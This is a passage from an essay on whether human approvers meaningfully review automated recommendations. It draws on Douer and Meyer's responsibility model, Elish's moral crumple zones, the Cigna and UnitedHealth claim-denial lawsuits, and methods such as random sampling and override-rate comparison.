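| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

"Responsibility" here means causal contribution, which is how much an official's involvement changes the results. It does not measure whether she judges well or improves them. An official who ignores the program and tosses a coin scores 100%, while one who reads every file carefully and finds nothing to correct scores 0%.

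Douer and Meyer also used it to predict how much a sensible person would contribute. Their example was a weapon system that identifies targets but lets an operator overrule it. The calculation needs four inputs: how common real targets are, how well the operator can tell them from other objects, how well the machine can, and how good or bad each correct or mistaken action is. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, the operator's predicted share fell below 20%. When it was three times as good, the share was close to zero.

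This result assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has information independent of the machine's. It also assumes that the operator and the machine's designers agree about how bad each mistake is, and that nobody's abilities change over time. Real approvers won't meet all these assumptions, but the reason for the result is simply that a sensible person relies more on an adviser who is usually right.

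When an agency buys a better program, the person who approves its results contributes less, even if she works as carefully as before. She still signs each letter and has the same formal responsibility for it. Requiring her to overrule the program more often would give her back some influence over the outcomes, but mostly by adding mistakes.

An official can contribute more when she and the program's designers disagree about values. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the machine was three times as good as the operator, but one of them needed more than ten times as much evidence as the other before calling something a target. The operator's share then rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. Similarly, a benefits official could contribute a great deal if she thinks wrongly stopping a payment is far worse than the designers thought it was, even if she is much worse than the program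 at spotting fraud. But claimants' results would then depend on which official they got.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested their predictions on 60 students. Each student acted as a factory inspector, using the length of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. After 50 practice trials with each of two systems, the students did 50 more that counted towards their score. The better system correctly classified 87% of good items and 87% of defective ones.

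The model predicted that students who found the rectangles hard to tell apart would contribute 12% when they used the better system. They contributed 46%, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. These students rejected advice they should have trusted, and the doctors in Pakistan sometimes made the opposite mistake. Both groups had trouble telling which advice to follow, and telling them all to trust the machine more, or less, would help one group and harm the other.

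A very accurate machine rarely makes mistakes, which can make them harder for an approver to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for tools in simulated luggage scans missed 7% of them when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. An approver who has seen 500 sound recommendations in a row may be similarly likely to miss a bad one.

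### People who take the blame

When something goes wrong, people tend to focus on whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people who built it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early newspaper headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level the operators needed to know. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that helped start the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor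 down to fix it.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But engineers had designed a job in which someone had to stay alert for hours while the car did nearly everything, and people are bad at staying alert in those conditions.

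Elish's account fits the operators at Three Mile Island better than it fits an official who approves thousands of results without reading them. The operators thought they were responding to the state of the reactor, whereas the official knows she has not looked at the files. She can fairly be blamed for agreeing to sign them, but a manager who gave her one second for each file is at least as much to blame.

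### Doctors who sign denials

American health insurers generally pay only for treatment that is "medically necessary". Many insurers' policies promise that a doctor or other clinician will apply this standard. In lawsuits filed in 2023, patients allege that Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, left the judgement to software. Neither case has reached trial.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process checks whether a test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. The news organisation ProPublica, citing company documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* also quotes Cigna calling the report "misleading and inflammatory". If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors spent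 about 100 hours in total on the denials.

Cigna describes PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and says that it is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). The patients' argument hardly depends on whether PxDx counts as AI. If a policy covered a test only for listed diagnoses, checking a patient's diagnosis against the list would be a determination, and software could do it. But the patients argue that their plans promised a medical director's judgement about whether the treatment was necessary.

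In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna had argued that it complied with the plans because its doctors used the process. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was interpreting the plans, and he assumed for this ruling that the patients' account of the facts was true. He also dismissed some claims, including those of three patients whose cases Cigna said had not gone through PxDx.

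The patients still have to prove their allegations. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that PxDx saved Cigna the cost of doctors' time, and that Cigna knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides then asked the court for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected policyholders.

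In the UnitedHealth case, Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and the company stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. They allege that the company relied on nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. Even an accurate estimate of the average stay for similar patients would not show that Lokken was ready to go home.

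Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length predicted by the nH Predict tool. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry, and no court has yet ruled on what the documents show. If his account is right, staff had the facts and medical knowledge to disagree with the tool but were not really free to do so. UnitedHealth says that the tool only supports care and that qualified doctors decide what is medically necessary.

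The "90% error rate" often attributed to the tool comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of denied patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company started using the tool and the subsidiary behind it. That is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong.

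The judge let the families' contract claims proceed because the policies promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, including staff performance reviews and some documents from before it used the tool, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those records could help show whether doctors were able to disagree with the tool's prediction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and sets a trial-ready date of about December 2027.

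Some states have legislated without waiting for the courts. Since January 2025 California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent clinician has to make that judgement after considering the patient's own history. Since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Both laws let insurers automate approvals. They set no minimum time for a review, so regulators may have to decide whether a doctor who spent a few seconds on a file exercised any judgement. State laws like these generally don't cover Medicare Advantage plans such as Lokken's, or the many employer plans that only federal law governs.

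### Making review real

An official could write down her own view before she sees the program's, so that the recommendation doesn't influence her first reading of the file. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. For a waiver, where the agency wants the official's own judgement, this independence may still be worth having. But forming her own view first takes the official as long as deciding the case without the program, so it saves no work.

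Checking a random sample takes less work than having a person review every case. The NSW Ombudsman recommends regularly setting aside random cases for people to decide independently of the system, though its guidance reports no trial of the method. If a program gets 2% of cases wrong, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include at least one of the errors. If it mishandles one unusual group that makes up 1 in 1,000 cases, the same sample has only about a 26% chance of including any of that group's cases. An agency would therefore need to add extra cases of the kinds it worries about. Sampling helps the agency measure how well the program works, but people outside the sample still don't get a human decision.

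Many organisations instead count how often staff override the program, and Wagner treats regular disagreement as a sign of real review. Suppose a program wrongly recommends refusing 50 of 1,000 claims. One official reads the files and reverses those 50 refusals. Another reverses 50 of the 1,000 recommendations at random, which on average corrects two or three mistakes and creates 47 or 48 new ones. Both have an override rate of 5%. A third official who reverses nothing might not be reading the files, or might be working with a better program. If a manager sets a target for overrides, staff can meet it without reading any more files.

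The rate is more useful when the agency has something to compare it with. For determinations, a manager can add a few files with known errors to the queue and see who catches the errors. For decisions, she can compare officials who see the recommendation with officials who decide similar cases without it. If those who don't see it would grant 20% of the waivers that the program refuses, and those who see it grant 1%, the recommendation is probably replacing the officials' judgement. The comparison wouldn't show which group was right, and the program might have drawn attention to facts that the officials without it missed. But the agency could no longer assume that its approvers would have reached the same answers on their own.

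Another approach is to send people only the cases that most need them, instead of asking them to approve everything. The strongest evidence for this is a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, software scored the scans for half of the women, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, and a biopsy could confirm what they found. An agency that refers unusual waivers to its officials has no comparable test to confirm their judgements, and somebody has to decide which waivers count as unusual.

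Referring only some cases at least gives reviewers more time for each. If an office has 40 hours a week to review 2,400 cases, each case gets one minute. If it refers only 120 of them, each gets 20 minutes, long enough to read a letter and perhaps phone the claimant. The office would then have to admit that no person is deciding the other 2,280 cases, and show that the law allows a program to settle them.
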